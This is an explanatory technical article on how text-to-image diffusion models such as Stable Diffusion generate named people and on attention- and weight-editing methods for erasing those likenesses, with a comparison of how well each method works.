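# Stopping generative models from producing specific people by editing attention and activations

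## How an image model produces a named person

Text-to-image models are neural networks that generate pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the web. Many of the captions name people, so the models can produce recognisable likenesses of actors, politicians and others with many photographs online. Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, object or style, called the target. Concepts that the edit should leave unchanged are called retained concepts. Researchers attempt something similar with language models, where a person's identity consists of facts tied to a name rather than a recognisable face. The main dispute about all these edits is whether they remove a model's ability to produce the person or only stop the usual prompts from working.

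Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that anyone can download. Newer models have long produced better pictures, but researchers know this one's parts well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides it into a text encoder, a network that removes noise step by step, and an autoencoder that converts between pictures and a compressed form. The prompt "a photo of Brad Pitt" passes through all three.

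### From a name to 77 vectors

A tokeniser splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table converts each number into a vector. A transformer, a network in which each position can draw on other positions, then turns these vectors into the text embeddings that the rest of the model receives. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, the developers took this text encoder, already trained, from CLIP, a system that matches pictures with captions, and kept it unchanged.

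The output always has the same size, which *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't* (Li, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2024) gives as 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. One vector is for a start-of-text symbol, one is for each token of the prompt, and the rest are for end-of-text symbols. If each of the five words in "a photo of Brad Pitt" is one token, 71 of the 77 vectors are for end-of-text symbols.

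The end-of-text vectors carry information about the prompt, even though they look like filler. The encoder uses a causal mask, so each position draws only on the positions before it (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024, *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The vector for "photo" therefore contains nothing about Brad Pitt, and the vector for "Brad" contains nothing about the surname. The vector for "Pitt" and all 71 end-of-text vectors can combine both names. In a longer prompt such as "Brad Pitt eating an apple", the vectors for the words after the name also contain some information about it.

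### Denoising and cross-attention

The model mostly operates on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. In Stable Diffusion 1, the autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel picture, with 786,432 colour values, becomes a 64 by 64 by 4 latent, with 16,384 numbers.

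Generation starts from a latent of random noise. A denoising network estimates the noise in the latent, a sampling rule removes some of it, and the process repeats, often for 50 steps. The decoder half of the autoencoder then turns the clean latent into a picture. To train the network, developers add known noise ε to the latent of a real image and adjust the weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖². Here z_t is the noisy latent, t the noise level, c the text embeddings of the caption, and ε_θ the network's estimate of the noise. A higher t means more noise, so generation starts at a high t and ends at zero.

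The noise level and the prompt reach the network by separate routes. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that the noise level enters by simple addition, whereas the text enters through cross-attention, a layer in which each patch of the image reads information from the words. Cross-attention computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds one row, called a query, for each image patch. The layer computes each query by multiplying the patch's current features by a weight matrix W_Q. K and V each hold one row for each of the 77 text embeddings. The key matrix W_K turns an embedding into a key, which is compared with the queries. The value matrix W_V turns the same embedding into a value, which holds the content passed to the patches. Kᵀ is K with rows and columns exchanged, so QKᵀ is a table of scores with a row for every patch and a column for every text position. d is the number of entries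 in a query or key, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax exponentiates each score in a row and divides by the row's total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives each patch a weighted average of the values.

The column of weights for "Pitt", arranged in the shape of the image, is that word's attention map. In a portrait, the weights over the face should be high.

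The text embeddings stay the same throughout the run, so within a given layer the keys and values for "Pitt" are identical at step 1 and step 50, and only the queries change. All information from the prompt must pass through the W_K and W_V of some cross-attention layer. This makes the two matrices an obvious place to intervene, although the model's ability to draw a face lies elsewhere in the network.

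One more operation strengthens the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, run the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference. In its common form the rule is

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, ∅) + s · [ε_θ(z_t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, ∅)]

where ∅ is the empty prompt, s the guidance scale and ε̃ the estimate that the sampler uses. With s = 1 the rule changes nothing. The sample code of CompVis sets s to 7.5, so the prompt's contribution counts seven and a half times over. Higher values give pictures that fit the prompt better and vary less. For the rule to work the network must also cope with an empty prompt, and the developers of version 1.4 therefore dropped the text from 10% of the training examples. Guidance matters for erasure because it amplifies whatever an edit leaves behind in the text embeddings, weak traces of a name included.

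### Why the name has no single location

Deleting the embedding of a name may not be enough to remove the person, because the end-of-text embeddings can carry the same information. Li and colleagues tested this with an object. Stable Diffusion tends to draw glasses when the prompt is "a man without glasses". The glasses remained when Li and colleagues set only the embedding of "glasses" to zero, and also when they set only the end-of-text embeddings to zero. Setting both to zero removed the glasses but often changed other parts of the picture too. The end-of-text embeddings are also highly repetitive. Over 100 generated images, Li and colleagues could rebuild nearly the same picture from about eight independent directions among them.

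In a related experiment in *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end-of-text symbol, and the model still drew a puppy. Their erasure method starts by removing such traces of the target concept from the surrounding words. Neither experiment used a person's name, but the encoder processes names by the same mechanism, so they probably behave the same way.

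The importance of the filler positions is less settled. Yu and colleagues found that blocking the embeddings of meaningful words changed the picture greatly, while blocking the same number of filler embeddings hardly changed it, and that filler has less influence the farther it is from the prompt. *STEDiff* (2026) reports a similar decline, which is sharper for complicated prompts. *Padding Tone* (2025), which tested six models on 500 prompts, found that padding has practically no effect in Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, while Stable Diffusion 3 and the newer model FLUX write information into it during denoising. This conflicts less directly with the glasses experiment than it seems to, because the padding in Stable Diffusion 1 consists of end-of-text symbols, and *Padding Tone* treats CLIP's end-of-text symbol as a special case that carries meaning. Still, a finding about where version 1.4 encodes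 a name may not hold for its successors.

The likeness also develops over the course of generation. Lu and colleagues compare prompts for two actors, Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. Early in the run, both prompts produce a vague outline that could be anybody. The individual face emerges after a turning point, and the details fill in from there. An edit to the early steps may therefore affect images of everyone named Paul, including people it was not meant to block.

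Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide better measurements in *UIFace*. Their model generates only faces, and its input is a vector from a face recogniser instead of text. They supplied this vector during one stretch of the 1,000 noise levels and an empty input during the rest, then measured how similar the resulting faces of one person were. Supplying the vector early barely helped, whereas supplying it late raised the similarity quickly. This supports the account of the two Pauls, though by analogy, since the model wasn't given names.

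FLUX can produce a likeness in few steps, but this doesn't settle at which noise level the face becomes individual. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (2026) reports average similarity to the intended person of 0.505 with 4 steps, 0.615 with 8 and 0.589 with 28. It interprets these results as showing that identity emerges early, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. But a four-step run also goes from pure noise to a finished picture, only in larger jumps.

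### Ways of changing the model, and two outcomes

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer outputs for one patch or word during a run. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations differ for every prompt and every starting noise. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a concept, such as a particular person. Adding it to the activations while the model runs should strengthen the concept in the image, and subtracting it should weaken the concept, in both cases without changing the weights.

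Other methods do change the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains two thin matrices, B and D, and uses W + BD in place of a weight matrix W. This requires training far fewer parameters than retraining all of W. A 768 by 320 matrix has 245,760 entries, while a rank-4 addition needs only 4,352. LoRA can be used to add a behaviour or remove one.

Personalisation means teaching a model a particular person or object from a few pictures. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists three methods. DreamBooth retrains all the model's weights, LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and searches for a new text embedding that makes it draw the person in the pictures. Textual Inversion is a problem for anyone who wants to erase a person, because it shows that a model can draw somebody without a name in the prompt, as long as some input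 produces that person's likeness.

Suppression and removal look the same in ordinary use, because the target stops appearing in both cases. Suppression leaves the model still able to produce the target. Removal means that the model can no longer produce it and relearns it no faster than a model that never learned it. Personalisation can teach almost any model a new face, so a face that returns after training is evidence against removal only if it returns faster than such a model would learn it.

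The crudest edit, deleting a name's tokens from the dictionary, clearly suppresses the person rather than making the model forget them. Zhang and colleagues consider this edit and object that a user could still recover the person by Textual Inversion. Deleting the tokens of "Hillary Clinton" could also spoil prompts for "Bill Clinton". Whether more careful edits do better has to be tested, and researchers have recovered supposedly erased concepts after many of them.

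Legal and policy writers use "removal" and "suppression" a little differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as eliminating the influence of particular training examples on the weights, and the reference method is to train a new model without them. Suppression concerns the model's outputs. The paper stresses that removal in this sense doesn't guarantee suppression. A model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still produce something that resembles Spiderman, because models generalise. Removal probably comes closer to guaranteeing suppression for people, since a specific face is hard to infer from other faces, but a search for the person's name could miss a paparazzi photograph whose caption doesn't include it.

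### Deciding whether the person is in the picture

Researchers can't look at every picture, so they leave the verdict to one of two kinds of recogniser.

A celebrity classifier picks a name from a fixed list. The usual choice is the Celebrity Detector, built by GIPHY (2019), an online library of short animations, to label its own content. One network finds the faces in an image. A second, trained to give pictures of the same person similar feature vectors, computes a vector for each face and predicts one of more than 2,300 celebrities. The program then groups similar faces and returns names with confidence scores. On a validation set of almost 1,000 celebrities, GIPHY reports 98% precision at 75% coverage, meaning that 98% of the detector's predictions were correct after the least certain quarter were excluded.

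Lu and colleagues used the detector to build a shared test of erasure. They selected 200 celebrities whose portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.4 the detector recognised with over 99% accuracy, marked 100 for erasure and 100 for retention, and counted how often its top prediction was the person in the prompt. In this test, the unedited model scored 96.48% on the erasure group and 93.88% on the retention group, so those figures, rather than 100%, are the baseline for an edited model's scores.

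The method cannot test for anyone outside the list, which excludes nearly all private individuals. It also counts a picture as clean if the target ranks second. A low score may only mean that the edit has ruined the picture. Some editing methods produced fewer images containing a face, so Lu and colleagues also reported the share of images with a face.

A face-embedding comparison asks how close a generated face is to a photograph of one given person. The standard tool is the training method that Deng (2018), in *ArcFace*, proposed. A network maps each face to a vector, and training gives each person y a central direction. For a single picture of person y, the loss is

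L = −log [ exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / ( exp(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_{j≠y} exp(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where θ_y is the angle between the picture's vector and the centre of the right person, θ_j the angle to the centre of another person j, and s a scaling factor (unrelated to the guidance scale). The margin m is the point of the method. It makes the correct match count as worse than it is, so the network has to pull pictures of one person closer together, and push different people further apart, than it otherwise would. As *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) notes, this helps the network with faces that it never saw in training.

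After training, the centres are no longer needed. To test for Brad Pitt, a researcher computes one vector from a real photograph and one from the generated picture, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means a close match. The comparison needs only a photograph, so it works for private people too, and it also measures partial resemblance. However, someone has to choose the cut-off above which two faces count as the same person, and results with different cut-offs are hard to compare. ArcFace also works best on finished pictures. *ReF-LDM* (2024), a study of face restoration, suggests that it gives little useful signal at very noisy steps, perhaps because the image model's half-formed predictions are too unlike the natural faces ArcFace was trained on.

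### Why people want likenesses gone, and what providers do outside the model

The most obvious motive is to prevent deepfakes, realistic fabricated images of real people, which Kim and Qi list along with misleading content and the manipulation of public opinion. CompVis's model card for Stable Diffusion names impersonation without consent as a misuse, but doesn't prevent it. A second motive is data protection. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Machine-learning researchers often take this to cover trained models as well as stored data. Bogen and colleagues call that reading open to debate, and they point out that a deletion request may have nothing to do with what a model outputs. Stopping the images may therefore be enough for someone worried about deepfakes, while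 someone who invokes the right to erasure may object to what remains in the weights.

Providers have several measures that don't edit the trained network. They can filter the training data or let people opt out of it, but Zhang and colleagues consider complete filtering nearly unfeasible with billions of web images. If someone opts out after training, removing their images from the data requires retraining the model, which Lu and colleagues put at more than 150,000 hours on A100 processors for Stable Diffusion. Filtering also doesn't always achieve much. In their test with 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 743 body parts in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 586 in pictures from version 2.1, whose developers had filtered out explicit images. That test concerned explicit content, and a filter for one person's name might do better or worse. Providers can also refuse prompts that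 contain certain names, or check each picture before the user sees it. Watermarks and tracing tools help identify the source of a fake, but only after someone has made it.

How well filters work depends on who runs the model. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own computers and users send prompts through a website or programming interface, so every request has to pass the filters. With public weights, users run the model themselves. The public files of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* include a safety checker as a separate component, and Lu and colleagues observe that people with access to the code can easily bypass such safeguards. Users can also leave out a steering vector if separate code applies it. A change to the weights is harder to remove because it is part of the file that people download. But users can also train the downloaded model further, and personalisation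 takes only a few photographs.

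## Training the model to stop attending to a name

Edits to the weights usually start with the cross-attention layers, because the prompt can affect the picture only through them. In 2023 three research groups published ways to train these layers until a chosen name no longer produced that person. One method lowers the attention that image patches give to the name. The other two change the noise that the network predicts when the name is in the prompt. All three use gradient training, in which each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model is from the desired behaviour.

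### Driving the attention map to zero

Forget-Me-Not, the method of Zhang and colleagues, works on the attention maps. To erase Elon Musk, it needs a few pictures of Musk, real or generated, and prompts that contain the name. At each step the program adds a random amount of noise to one picture, runs the denoising network on it with a prompt, and records the attention maps in every cross-attention layer. It then picks out the maps for the tokens of the name and computes

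L = Σ ‖A_name‖²

where A_name is one such map and the sum runs over all layers. The loss is the total of the squared attention weights, so it reaches zero only when no patch reads from the name. The method can work in as few as 35 steps, and erasing Musk took about 30 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues rejected two simple edits. Deleting the tokens in "Hillary Clinton" could also break "Bill Clinton". The other edit was to retrain the model to produce unrelated pictures for a name, but when they retrained "Johnny Depp" on pictures of ordinary men, visual details from those pictures turned up under other prompts. Their own method had smaller side effects. After they erased Elon Musk and Taylor Swift together, pictures of Bill Gates changed slightly in pose and style.

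Reducing attention to a name to near zero may not remove the name's influence, because other positions can also contain the name. The softmax weights for each patch sum to one, so lowering the weight on the name raises the total weight on the other positions. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, for example, blocking the first position leaves 0.73 and 0.27 for the other two. If one of those holds an end-of-text embedding, which also contains the name, that copy now has more influence on the patch. Lu and colleagues, whose method combines an attention loss with a formula, saw a similar problem when they replaced a target's embedding, as the attention maps of the remaining words still showed the target's outline.

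The loss also does little to the value matrix. An attention map depends on queries and keys, so the map in one layer gives no training signal to that layer's W_V, which is trained only indirectly, through the maps of later layers. The value vector for "Musk" can therefore stay much as it was, while fewer patches attend to it. The loss has no term for the face itself. This fits Zhang and colleagues' definition of forgetting as separating a prompt from its visual content, which is closer to suppression than to removal.

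Their main measurement has the same limit. They used Textual Inversion to find the input embedding that best reproduces a set of photographs of Musk, then compared it with the embedding of the words "Elon Musk". The cosine similarity, averaged over five runs, was 0.943 in the original model and 0.848 in the edited one. The name was therefore further from the best input for drawing Musk, but the score doesn't show whether the edited model can still draw a good likeness from that input. The drop was also modest compared with the one for Van Gogh's style, where the similarity fell from 0.916 to 0.684.

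A prompt can produce a person's face without including their name. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt "James Bond" mostly produced Daniel Craig, presumably because he dominated the training pictures with that caption. After they weakened this association, other Bond actors appeared. If only the words "Daniel Craig" were erased, "James Bond" might still produce him.

### Training away from the person

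Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trained on the network's output instead of its attention maps. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), requires the name but no pictures. The goal is a model in which an image becomes less likely the better it fits the name:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

Here x is an image, c the name, and P_old(c | x) the probability, according to the original model, that the name fits the image. The number η sets the strength of the edit. By Bayes' rule, P_old(c | x) is proportional to P_old(x | c) / P_old(x). In a diffusion model, the gradient of a log-probability corresponds to a noise prediction, so the goal translates into a target for the predicted noise:

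ε_target = ε_old(z_t, ∅) − η · [ε_old(z_t, c) − ε_old(z_t, ∅)]

The bracketed term is the name's contribution to the prediction. Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of this term to strengthen a prompt's effect, whereas ESD subtracts it.

In each training step, the model being edited generates a partly denoised picture from the name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the two predictions are used to calculate ε_target. The edited model then predicts the noise with the name, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and ε_target. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the full formula for this loss. Gandikota and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

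After this training, guidance can push the picture away from the person as strongly as it previously pushed it toward them. Suppose that, for one number in the noise prediction, the original model predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the name. With η = 1, the training target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. At the usual guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's final estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. A perfectly trained edited model gives 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided that its empty-prompt prediction hasn't changed.

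The formula doesn't specify what should replace the target. *All but One* (2023) argues that ESD tends to turn a target into something completely unrelated and to disturb other concepts. A larger η disturbs other concepts more. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity, raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity cases erased from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects grew from 7% to 34%.

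The effect also depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes only the others. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-x for targets that people request by name. When they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, traces of his style also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x mostly affected prompts that named him. In one study, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale how likely a picture was to be by a given artist. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21, and those from ESD-x models averaged 1.12. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also favors ESD-x, because ESD-u can badly damage concepts that were not meant to be erased.

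The original ESD experiments covered styles, objects and nudity, but not the faces of named people. ESD-x is the natural choice for people because a person's name is more like an artist's name than like nudity, which can appear without any explicit word in the prompt.

### Training towards an anchor

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, specify the replacement. Their method, concept ablation, maps the target to a broader concept called the anchor. For Brad Pitt, the anchor could be "a man". "A photo of Brad Pitt" should then produce what the model would draw for "a photo of a man". The loss is

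L = w_t · ‖ sg[ε_θ(z_t, t, c_anchor)] − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_target) ‖

where w_t is a weight for the noise level, and c_anchor and c_target are the embeddings of two prompts that differ only in the name. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the anchor prediction as fixed. Only the prediction for the target moves, and the "man" prompt doesn't drift towards Brad Pitt.

To prepare the training data for an object or character, Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the anchor, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and then inserted the target's name into the prompts. They also added the ordinary training loss on the anchor's pictures to keep the anchor intact. The process took about five minutes per concept. A variant trains the model on anchor pictures captioned with the target's name, without comparing predictions. It converged more slowly and did worse on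 some characters, including the cartoon fish Nemo.

Their targets were mostly characters, such as Grumpy Cat and R2D2, and artistic styles. They compared training only the key and value matrices with training only the text embedding of the name. The embedding edit failed when a prompt contained a small spelling mistake, but the matrix edit still worked. This matters for people's names, which users often misspell by accident and can easily misspell on purpose.

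One experiment did involve a real person, the American evangelist Anne Graham Lotz. Given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Stable Diffusion produced near-copies of one training image in 26.5% of attempts. After Kumari and colleagues retrained all the weights of the denoising network, the rate fell to zero. But the test counted only copies of that image, so the retrained model may still have been able to draw a good likeness of her.

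### What the prediction losses leave in place

ESD and concept ablation go further than Forget-Me-Not in two ways. They can change the value matrices, since changing a value vector is one way to change the prediction, and they act on the whole prompt, including the end-of-text embeddings. However, their losses apply only to the prompts used in training, and the cross-attention versions don't change the weights of the layers that build the picture.

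The layers outside cross-attention hold much of the model's visual knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on the word, but self-attention, which passes information between image patches, contributed to the car's features in both pictures. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) describes cross-attention training as loosening the link between image queries and the target's key. In its test with nudity, training the other layers erased much more than training cross-attention. The same is probably true of faces, though neither experiment used them.

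The two groups drew different conclusions about security. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users can't circumvent their edit even if they have the weights. Kumari and colleagues warned that anyone with the weights can teach the concept to the model again, and that a search over prompts might recover it even without the weights. They also found that after they erased Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. Later attacks recovered supposedly erased concepts from models edited with either method, which supports the more cautious view.

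### The three methods on the same celebrities

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) compare the methods on real people, a comparison the original papers lack. They erased 50 celebrities with each method and used GIPHY's detector to check the pictures. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector recognised the person named in the prompt, before and after the edit.

| Method and base model | Erased person | Random other celebrities | Similar celebrities | Training time |
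|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 90.5% → 78.0% | 81.7% → 69.8% | 84.4% → 67.5% | 371 s |
| Concept ablation, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.7% → 29.0% | 78.7% → 89.6% | 82.2% → 87.2% | 531 s |
| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.7% → 3.2% | 78.7% → 78.1% | 82.2% → 68.6% | 798 s |

Forget-Me-Not barely worked: recognition of the erased person fell by 12.5 percentage points, but recognition of random other celebrities fell by 11.9, so most of the effect may have been general damage to faces. It was tested on a different base model, so a direct comparison with the other two methods is uncertain. Wei and colleagues also needed far longer than 30 seconds, probably because their version included Textual Inversion, which Zhang and colleagues treat as optional.

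Concept ablation may work better than Wei and colleagues found, because they used its weaker variant, which trains on recaptioned pictures. They also used more denoising steps to generate pictures for this method than for the others, which could explain why retained celebrities became easier to recognise after the edit.

ESD erased the most, but it visibly worsened the model's pictures of people who resemble the target. *TEA* (2026) notes that pictures without a face count as "not recognised", which may explain some of ESD's success. ESD tends to produce unrelated content, so it would help to know how many of the pictures contained a face, but Wei and colleagues don't report this.

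Researchers still use both prediction losses as baselines, but with different settings. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) trains concept ablation for 100 steps and ESD-x for 200. Its ESD-x setup uses a fifth of the original steps and ten times the original learning rate, so two papers that report results for "ESD" may have tested rather different edits.

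The choice of training prompts also matters. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) erased ten celebrities at once and compared training on the bare name with training on varied prompts about the person. The varied prompts erased the ten more effectively and did less harm to the model's pictures of 15 other celebrities, as measured by a vision-language model's ratings of how closely each picture resembled the real person. This fits the design of the losses, which give no direct signal about prompts not used in training.

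### Gates on the keys and values

Carter (2025), in *ACE*, returned to the attention layers but intervened on both the keys and the values. The method multiplies them by a gate:

K̃ = K ⊙ (1 − m gᵀ),  Ṽ = V ⊙ (1 − m gᵀ)

The mask m has one entry per text position, and each entry is 1 for a token of the target's name and 0 otherwise. The gate g has one entry per component of a key or value, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If every entry of g is 1, the name's key and value both become zero. Patches still attend to the name, because a score of zero gets a positive softmax weight, but the name contributes nothing because its value is zero. Smaller entries in g remove only part of the key and value.

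A formula sets the initial value of the gate g from the difference between the attention outputs with and without the name. Carter omits the derivation. About 200 training steps then refine the gate, using both prompts that name the target and prompts written by GPT-4 that only describe it. This takes about five seconds per concept.

Carter erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a face recogniser then identified them in 1.2% of pictures. The rate was 15% with the gates alone and 8% with fine-tuning but no descriptive prompts. These figures deserve some caution because the paper cites a results table it doesn't contain, and its text gives no recognition rate for the 100 celebrities who were supposed to remain.

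The gate acts only where the mask marks a token, so it has no effect on a prompt that describes the person without naming them. Any protection against such prompts has to come from the few other parameters that Carter trains, such as those of the normalisation layers. Carter also suggests that a provider could switch the gate on and off. That is convenient on a hosted model, but it means the original key and value matrices are still in the model, so someone with the files could delete the gate.

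### Pushing and pulling the name's vectors

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, exclude such detachable parts and retrain the key and value matrices themselves. Their main loss has two terms for each matrix:

L_push = max( sim(Wp, W₀p) − m_push, 0 )

L_pull = max( m_pull − sim(Wp, W₀a) / sim(W₀p, W₀a), 0 )

W₀ is the original matrix and W the edited one. The vector p is the embedding of a token from the target's name, a is the embedding of the anchor ("person" for celebrities), and sim is cosine similarity. The push term moves the name's key or value away from its old direction until the similarity between the new and old vectors falls to m_push. The pull term keeps the new vector from losing too much of its original similarity to "person". Both terms have a limit, unlike a loss that always rewards a bigger change.

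The ratio in the pull term matters because names start at very different distances from the anchor. Across 50 celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original similarity to the anchor averaged 0.48 but ranged from 0.13 to 0.88. Chatthee and colleagues set m_pull to 0.40, so a vector that starts at 0.88 must stay above about 0.35, and one that starts at 0.13 must stay above only 0.05. A fixed threshold of 0.35 would force the second vector to become more like "person" than it was originally. In their tests, a fixed threshold gave a worse balance between erasure and damage than the ratio did.

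Two further terms preserve the anchor's own keys and values and the model's prediction for an empty prompt. Training takes 1,000 steps. The loss covers every token of the name and the end-of-text embedding, so it addresses both gaps in Forget-Me-Not: the unchanged values and the second copy of the name. But the end-of-text embedding also encodes the rest of the scene, and in a preliminary comparison, pushing only the name's tokens changed the pose and background less.

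The celebrity tests used Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie and David Beckham, with 100 pictures of each after erasure and 50 other celebrities to measure the damage. Chatthee and colleagues report the results only as a plot, in which none of the seven rival methods, including ESD and concept ablation, erased the targets better for the same amount of damage. Lowering m_push from 0.80 to 0.20 moved the pictures steadily further from the target, so this setting can control the strength of erasure. In a small trial on FLUX with Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse as targets, they remained detectable in 1% of pictures.

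The comparison may favour the new method somewhat. Chatthee and colleagues chose its settings using a separate group of celebrities, but ran the other methods with their recommended settings. Some of those methods normally train with a list of people to preserve, and the researchers gave them only the anchor.

Push-pull training changes what a name contributes to the picture, but it edits only the key and value matrices and leaves all other weights unchanged, including those that shape faces. A different input embedding could therefore still bring the person back if it produces keys and values similar to the name's original ones. Chatthee and colleagues didn't train against searches for such inputs, and when they erased nudity, one of the two attacks they tried still recovered it in most attempts.

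## Rewriting the attention matrices by formula

A single calculation can also change the key and value matrices, without gradient training. Both matrices act linearly on the text embeddings, so least squares, the method often used to fit a straight line to a set of points, can find a matrix that gives some embeddings new outputs and leaves the outputs of others alone. The basic calculation takes under a minute and needs a list of names but no pictures.

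### The least-squares edit

In 2023, Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov applied this idea to cross-attention. Their method, TIME, changes a model's default assumptions, for example that roses are red. The user supplies a source prompt ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses"), and TIME finds the matrix W that minimises

Σ_i ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

Here c_i is the embedding of a token in the source prompt, v_i* is the output that the original matrix W_old gives for the matching token in the destination prompt, and λ sets how strongly W must resemble W_old. The second term penalizes changes in all directions of the embedding space equally, regardless of which concepts they affect. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that an edit that makes doctors female might therefore make teachers female too.

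Their own method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), adds a list of concepts to retain. Its loss is

L(W) = Σ_i ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_j ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

where the first sum runs over the embeddings to erase and the second over the embeddings to retain. To erase Brad Pitt, c_i would be the embedding of his name and v_i* the original output for a replacement such as "person". If a name has several tokens, UCE matches its last token to the last token of the replacement.

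The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to W is zero:

2 Σ_i (W c_i − v_i*) c_iᵀ + 2 Σ_j (W c_j − W_old c_j) c_jᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms with W on the left gives

W ( Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ ) = Σ_i v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old c_j c_jᵀ

and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the bracket gives the new matrix:

W = ( Σ_i v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_j W_old c_j c_jᵀ ) ( Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_j c_j c_jᵀ )⁻¹

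The last step works only if the bracket has an inverse. Each embedding raises the rank of the bracket by at most one, so if embeddings have 768 numbers, the two lists need at least 768 independent entries between them. UCE guarantees an inverse by adding 768 artificial entries to the retained list, one along each coordinate axis. If the retained list contains only these entries, the formula reduces to TIME's. MEMIT, a method for changing many facts in a language model at once, uses the same algebra.

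### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and that W_old is the 2×2 identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The target is at (1, 0) and should now produce (0, 1). One retained person is at (0.6, 0.8). Without the artificial entries, the first bracket of the formula has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64). The second has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). Multiplying the first bracket by this inverse gives the edited matrix, with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25).

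This matrix correctly sends the target's embedding from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves the retained person's at (0.6, 0.8). But it also moves a third person, who is on neither list, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.95). The third person's original embedding equals 0.35 times the target's plus 0.75 times the retained person's. Because the matrix is linear, the third person moves 35% as far as the target, despite being more similar to the retained person (cosine 0.96) than to the target (0.80).

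Adding the third person to the retained list doesn't solve the problem, because a 2×2 matrix can't meet three such conditions at once. The formula then finds a compromise:

| Person | Ideal output | Output with two people on the retained list |
|---|---|---|
| Target (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.07, 0.93) |
| First retained person (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.76, 0.64) |
| Second retained person (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.59, 0.81) |

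The erasure is now incomplete, and the edit has also moved the first retained person, whom the earlier edit did not change. Real embeddings have room for many more people, but the artificial entries always make UCE's result a compromise to some extent.

### How long the retained list has to be

Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on artistic styles, objects, the gender and race of people shown in various professions, and nudity, but not on the faces of named people. In their largest test, they erased some of 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and put the others on the retained list. They used the CLIP score to measure how well the model's pictures matched ordinary captions. The score fell from 31.32 before the edit to 30.08 after they erased 100 artists and 21.06 after they erased 500. Even when they erased only ten artists, they needed at least 500 others on the list to leave the remaining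 styles almost unchanged.

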